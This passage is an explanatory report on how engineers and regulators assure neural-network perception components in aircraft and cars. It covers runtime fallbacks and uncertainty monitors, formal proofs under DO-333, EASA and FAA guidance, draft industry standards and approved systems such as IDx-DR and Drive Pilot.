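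Salay and Czarnecki adapt the pattern to classification by making the switch depend on the network's confidence. If the pedestrian detector has low confidence about an object, a simple rule takes over and treats anything shorter than their eight-foot height limit as a pedestrian, which would be too cautious to do all the time.

The adapted version gives a much weaker guarantee, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If it classifies a pedestrian as a post box with 99% confidence, the switch keeps the network in control, however well engineers have verified the fallback. Similar signals from inside a network detected only about a fifth of its errors in the runway-monitoring experiment.

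### A monitor for a taxiing aircraft

In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) tested a more elaborate signal that could trigger a fallback. They trained a network with more than two million parameters on images from clear days at noon, and used it in a flight simulator to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway. A second model, a Gaussian process, used the network's internal features to predict the error in each estimate and the uncertainty of that prediction.

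The researchers fitted the second model to 600 samples taken at noon on clear and overcast days, then tested it on other samples from the same conditions. The actual error was within one predicted standard deviation 68% of the time and within two 91% of the time, compared with 68% and 95% for a normal distribution. The model predicted the spread of typical errors well, but errors beyond two standard deviations, which matter most for safety, were nearly twice as common as expected.

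In a run of about 1,200 samples from a clear day, the model was highly uncertain about the first 350 or so, and some actual errors fell outside even its wide limits. Asaadi and colleagues conclude that neither the network nor the second model could be trusted on those samples, and suspect that the 600 samples had covered those conditions poorly. A switch based on this uncertainty would have rejected more than a quarter of the run, even though the weather and time of day matched the network's training. Uncertainty also rose in fog and at six in the evening, as it should in a monitor for unfamiliar conditions.

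The experiment demonstrated the monitoring half of a Simplex system. Asaadi and colleagues did not connect the signal to a fallback controller, and they left it to future work to determine how the predicted error relates to the probability of straying too far from the centre line.

### Guarding the component or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make a general case for fallbacks and other guards. They argue that engineers can assure a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely, which is infeasible for learned components. They conclude that developers should trust these components as little as possible and surround them with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe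 the goal as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They add that the layers should prevent any single failure from causing an accident.

The opposing view is that developers should assure the learned components themselves. One reason is that a guard may be too crude to replace what the network has learned, as with the child on the pavement. Another is that guards often need learned perception, so developers must still assure a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this second point and see a spectrum of approaches between the two views. For guards that use learned perception, they recommend learned software that differs from the main system's.

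Durand and colleagues combine the two approaches. They certify the detector by its performance, and conventional software also checks that the detected runway has a plausible shape and compares the resulting position with satellite navigation and radio guidance. These checks help justify a target of 10⁻⁴ for the detector instead of 10⁻⁹, which reduces the test from three billion approaches to 30,000. Bloomfield and Rushby's case is convincing when a guard can work from quantities such as distance and speed. Otherwise, developers need evidence about the network's accuracy, such as a tested perception contract, whichever view they prefer.

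### Where fallbacks fail

A fallback needs a safe state to reach. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but not safely on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. An aircraft on approach can abandon the landing and climb away, but it cannot stay airborne indefinitely, and low fuel or an engine failure may force it to land. Unnecessary braking is fairly safe for a car on an empty street but dangerous on a motorway. In such cases the set R may be small or even empty, and if it is empty, engineers have no fallback to verify.

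Even where a safe state exists, the fallback may depend on the same perception as the component it guards. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that a system needs a model of its surroundings to decide what to do. In a self-driving car, learned perception builds that model, and the paper argues that nobody can assure its accuracy. If the guard uses the network's list of objects and the network misses a cyclist, the guard will miss the cyclist too.

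A laser scanner gives the guard a separate way to detect the cyclist, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. A guard against running red lights needs to identify the light's colour and the lane it controls. It could use a second camera and a network trained on different images, but low sun behind the light might blind both cameras. A digital map can show that a light is ahead, and a radio signal from the light can transmit its colour without any image. At junctions without such a transmitter, the guard has to rely on a camera.

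## What certification rules accept as evidence

Authorities already accept proofs in place of some tests for conventional aircraft software. The main standard for this software is DO-178C, published in 2011 together with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. DO-333 was designed for handwritten code, but it sets out in detail when a proof counts as evidence, and an engineer can hold a proof about a neural network to the same conditions.

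### What a proof may replace

Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no requirement. A proof does not run the code, so it needs a substitute for this measurement. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, list the four activities that DO-333 puts in its place:

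1. Prove every requirement, and show that each assumption behind a proof is known, understood and justified.
2. Show that the requirements are complete, so that they specify an output for all input conditions.
3. Show that the code contains no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs.
4. Look for code that serves no requirement, by review instead of proof.

Airbus has replaced some of its unit tests with formal proofs on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each function in the code, and a theorem prover checks that the function satisfies them. Airbus still tests the integrated software, because the high-level requirements are written in ordinary language.

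Under DO-333, an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes the supplement's definition of a sound method as one that "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) describes two more conditions from the draft. Applicants must assess the tools that support the proof and qualify them where necessary. If they translate an informal requirement into mathematics, the translation must be conservative, so that whatever they prove about the formal version also holds for the original.

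In Joyce's example, a power controller responds to three inputs, and a simplified model omits one. In the model, the power stays off until a particular input arrives, but in the real controller the omitted input can also turn it on. The image generator in the taxiing study has a similar fault, because a camera can produce images that the generator cannot.

Joyce also warned that it was unclear what evidence of soundness, or of a conservative translation, an authority would accept. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* anticipated a need for more guidance too, and NASA funded a study of soundness issues in qualifying formal tools.

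### One robustness proof under these conditions

Suppose a verifier proves that a network classifies every image within two brightness levels of one photograph as a stop sign, and the applicant offers this proof as evidence that the network recognises stop signs in daylight.

| Condition | Does the proof meet it? |
|---|---|
| The property has an exact mathematical meaning | Yes |
| The method is sound | In theory, but rounding can undermine it |
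| The tool is trustworthy | Only if the applicant can qualify it |
| The assumptions are justified | Not for images in operation |
| The formal statement implies the requirement | No |
| The requirements specify an output for every input | No |

The network is a formula and the region is a set of inequalities, so the property is exact. But Ladner and colleagues report that tools interpreted such properties in subtly different ways because the verification competition's original specification format lacked a well-defined syntax. A version with a formal grammar came out in 2026.

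Rounding makes soundness harder to establish. The competition's organisers now check every counterexample on a fixed version of one program. If the network's outputs there miss the stated condition by no more than 0.0001, they do not penalise the tool. They acknowledge that borderline cases may give different results on other software, but an applicant needs a result that holds on the aircraft's own computer. One way to get it is to prove a slightly stronger property. For example, if rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, the verifier should show that the winning score leads by more than 0.002.

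The competition also includes networks with hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that report false proofs. Passing such a test is useful evidence for qualifying a tool, but the test covers only a limited set of cases.

The assumptions are a more serious obstacle. An engineer can justify an assumed range for a sensor reading from the sensor's design, but the robustness proof covers only near-copies of one photograph, which a camera in use will hardly ever produce. The formal statement therefore does not imply the requirement, since the network may miss the stop sign in every other image. The completeness condition is close to Salay and Czarnecki's definition of a complete specification, and nobody can supply such a specification for stop signs.

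The applicant could instead write a requirement that fits the proof, for example that changes of up to two brightness levels shall not alter the answer on any of 1,000 listed photographs. A sound verifier could prove this completely. The proof would be useful for certification only if the authority wants evidence of stability in its own right, as it does in Europe.

### European guidance for learned components

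EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It sets objectives for applicants and, where feasible, gives "anticipated" ways of meeting them. The agency does not regard it as definitive guidance.

The central idea is learning assurance, which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model performs well enough on new inputs. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why the older approach of measuring test coverage is inadequate. Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal nothing about missing requirements.

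Three groups of objectives matter most here. The first concerns data, which must be complete, accurate and correctly labelled for the intended operating conditions. Engineers can help show that the data is complete by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into bins and counting the empty ones, but they still depend on people to label images.

Applicants must also give numerical bounds on generalisation, the network's performance on inputs it has not seen. Suppose a detector is wrong on 2% of 10,000 independent test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true error rate is at most 3.2% with 95% confidence, if future images come from the same distribution.

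The remaining group concerns stability and robustness. Applicants must show that small disturbances do not cause large changes in the output and that the model still works under unusual conditions. Engineers can state the first requirement as a formal property, so a local robustness proof is direct evidence for it.

Sources differ on how strongly EASA favours formal methods. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) write that aviation guidance advocates them as a means of compliance, both for managing the learning process and for verifying the final model. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them as still "being explored". Werner (2026) writes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods applicants should use. Together, these accounts indicate that EASA suggests formal methods for some objectives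 but does not require them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* therefore seems to overstate their role when it describes European guidance as calling for verification against a formal specification.

EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. The levels for aviation software include A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept no learned components that include items at level A or B. This limit would probably allow a component whose worst failure is a missed runway, which Durand and colleagues class as major for an autonomous aircraft, but not one that could give a wrong latitude or pitch angle. Applicants also cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is part of a larger system. The limit avoids the need to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, but it excludes the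 functions for which a proof would be most valuable.

### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers the same two levels as the concept paper, human assistance and human-AI teaming. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) notes that it leaves room for controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas.

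The proposal is generic, so it does not by itself change the rules for aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each of these domains. EASA (2026) did not include the second proposal in a list of recent AI work presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September.

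That list includes a draft third issue of the concept paper, which EASA released in June and opened for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. EASA also acknowledged in the September paper that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

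### Proofs about the life of a bearing

EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined the use of proofs in ForMuLA, a joint study published in April 2023. They chose a network that uses sensor data to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property for Collins's remaining-life networks, which are now part of the verification competition.

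Robustness means that small changes in the readings have only a limited effect on the estimate. If x is a recorded set of readings and F is the network, the property has the form

for every x′ within δ of x: |F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ ε.

The benchmark varies δ from 5% to 40% and changes between 2 and 16 readings at a time. Monotonicity concerns the direction of the change. For example, readings that show more wear should not lead to a longer predicted life. The benchmark tests this with shifts of 5% to 20%. The third kind is an if-then rule. If the readings lie within given ranges, the estimate must also lie within a given range.

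Only the if-then rules exclude a network that gives the same estimate for every bearing. They are also the closest of the three to a conventional requirement. Engineers can write them because they know roughly how long a bearing in a given condition should last.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, wanted properties such as stability to hold for all inputs. To make verification practical, they replaced each global property with local ones around the points in a test dataset, then combined approximate proofs with simulations that searched for counterexamples. They left the question of how well the local properties represent the global one to future work. A successful proof therefore covers only the neighbourhoods of recorded data, as in image classification.

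EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need more development to handle larger models. EASA also reports that the project found some of these methods efficient for meeting objectives in the concept paper. This is probably the strongest official support so far for proofs about a learned component, but it comes from a research project and concerns a network that does not process images.

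ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is a standard for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry. It defines stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability properties, and covers solvers, abstract interpretation and model checking. An applicant could use the standard to describe a proof in standard terms, but would still have to show why the chosen property matters for safety.

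### The joint industry standard

Aviation authorities usually rely on standards that industry and regulators write together. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are preparing one for learned components, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and the committee's next meeting on 7 December. The supporting volume of use cases is due in mid-2027.

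SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines the draft after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and then stay fixed, and it stops at level C. Developers must first write system-level requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. They then define requirements for the learned component, collect and prepare data, divide the data into training, validation and test sets, and verify the datasets and the trained model against their requirements.

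According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must also show that the component's requirements are correct and complete. For a perception component, "complete" presumably means that the requirements cover the intended function, for instance by stating how often the component must detect a runway and under which conditions. It cannot reasonably mean that they fix the answer for every image. The committee's description of safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance" supports this reading.

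*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) proposes allowing a simple network even at level A if it has only a few numerical inputs with known limits. The developer would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour through formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. The proposal explicitly excludes images. Collision avoidance with a Safety Net could meet these conditions, but the draft standard offers no route for any learned component above level C, however well engineers can specify it.

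### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety relies on existing certification processes where they are adequate. It begins with less critical functions and with models that do not change after deployment.

The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished component. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and supply evidence:

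| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | how closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | what the model does inside and outside its ODD |
| Expected error | a statistical measure of error in use |
| Confidence | a statistical assessment of how good an output is |
| Sensitivity | how much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | whether the data cover all valid inputs |

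Sensitivity is easier to prove formally than precision, expected error or confidence, because it is close to local robustness. The other three depend on data and statistics. A proof about behaviour across a whole operational design domain (ODD) is feasible only for simple inputs.

The NASA recommendations by Agogino and colleagues, written partly to inform the FAA, list formal methods for specifying, analysing and checking properties as relevant evidence, along with evidence about data, model performance, implementation and integration into the aircraft. The NASA team did not consider how much of this evidence would be enough for a function of a given criticality, so an applicant can use the report to decide what evidence to collect but not how much.

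### Road vehicles and insufficient specifications

Road-vehicle standards treat a faulty component and an inadequate specification as separate problems. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which electrical or electronic systems fail to behave as designed. For software units, it recommends formal verification at its two strictest safety levels but does not require it.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise when a specification is insufficient, or when a sensor or algorithm does not perform well enough, even though nothing has broken. One example is an airbag that opens when the car hits a pothole. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the risk from known and unknown scenarios to an acceptable level.

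Under this standard, developers can make a safety argument without a complete specification. They treat gaps in the specification as a source of risk to search for and reduce. For unknown scenarios, they have to rely largely on statistics.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, set requirements for its datasets, and combine the evidence in a structured argument, as they do in AMLAS. A proof can support a step in that argument, but datasets and tests have to support the claim that the component recognises what is on the road.

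### Approvals so far

The clearest aviation precedent is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function partly because it is only advisory, which places it at level D. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA then approved a document setting out how this evidence could show compliance. Agreeing on this method does not in itself approve a product. As in collision avoidance, a conventional algorithm can supply reference answers.

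Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 list of its AI work mentions none, and neither source describes an approved aircraft function that interprets images or speech. EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies to be discussed at a conference that month.

Authorities in other fields have approved learned perception. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients, in which the system detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others. Those error rates would be unacceptable for landing an aircraft, but the agency classed the device as moderate risk, and patients who test negative return for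 another test after a year.

A road-vehicle approval involved more immediate danger. In December 2021, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives in motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver attends to something else. Perception in such systems generally relies on trained networks. The approval was based on UN Regulation 157, which contains a formal specification for the whole vehicle. If a slower car cuts in at constant speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

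v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The formula assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared after a short delay, so it resembles the rule for a safety envelope. It does not define what a car looks like to a camera. The evidence of compliance comes from an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation and from track and road tests, not from a proof that covers every image.

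### Evidence accepted under each document

The documents range from established standards to drafts and recommendations. The entries for proofs show where a proof could contribute, not where an authority requires one.

| Document | Formal proof | Tests and statistics | Evidence about data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | code meets a requirement, in place of some tests | code meets a requirement; some testing always necessary | no separate role |
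| EASA concept paper, 2024 | stability, robustness and some intended behaviour | performance and generalisation bounds | completeness, accuracy and labelling |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | model properties, up to level C | performance against set thresholds | quality and suitability of datasets |
| FAA expectations | mainly sensitivity | precision, expected error and confidence | coverage of valid inputs |
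| NASA recommendations, 2024 | any property that engineers can specify formally | performance and generalisation | representativeness, relevance, completeness and accuracy |
| ISO 26262 | correctness of software units | compliance with requirements | no separate role |
| ISO 21448 | part of a wider safety argument | remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios | coverage of driving scenarios |
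| ISO/PAS 8800 | part of a wider safety argument | performance of the AI component | dataset requirements |
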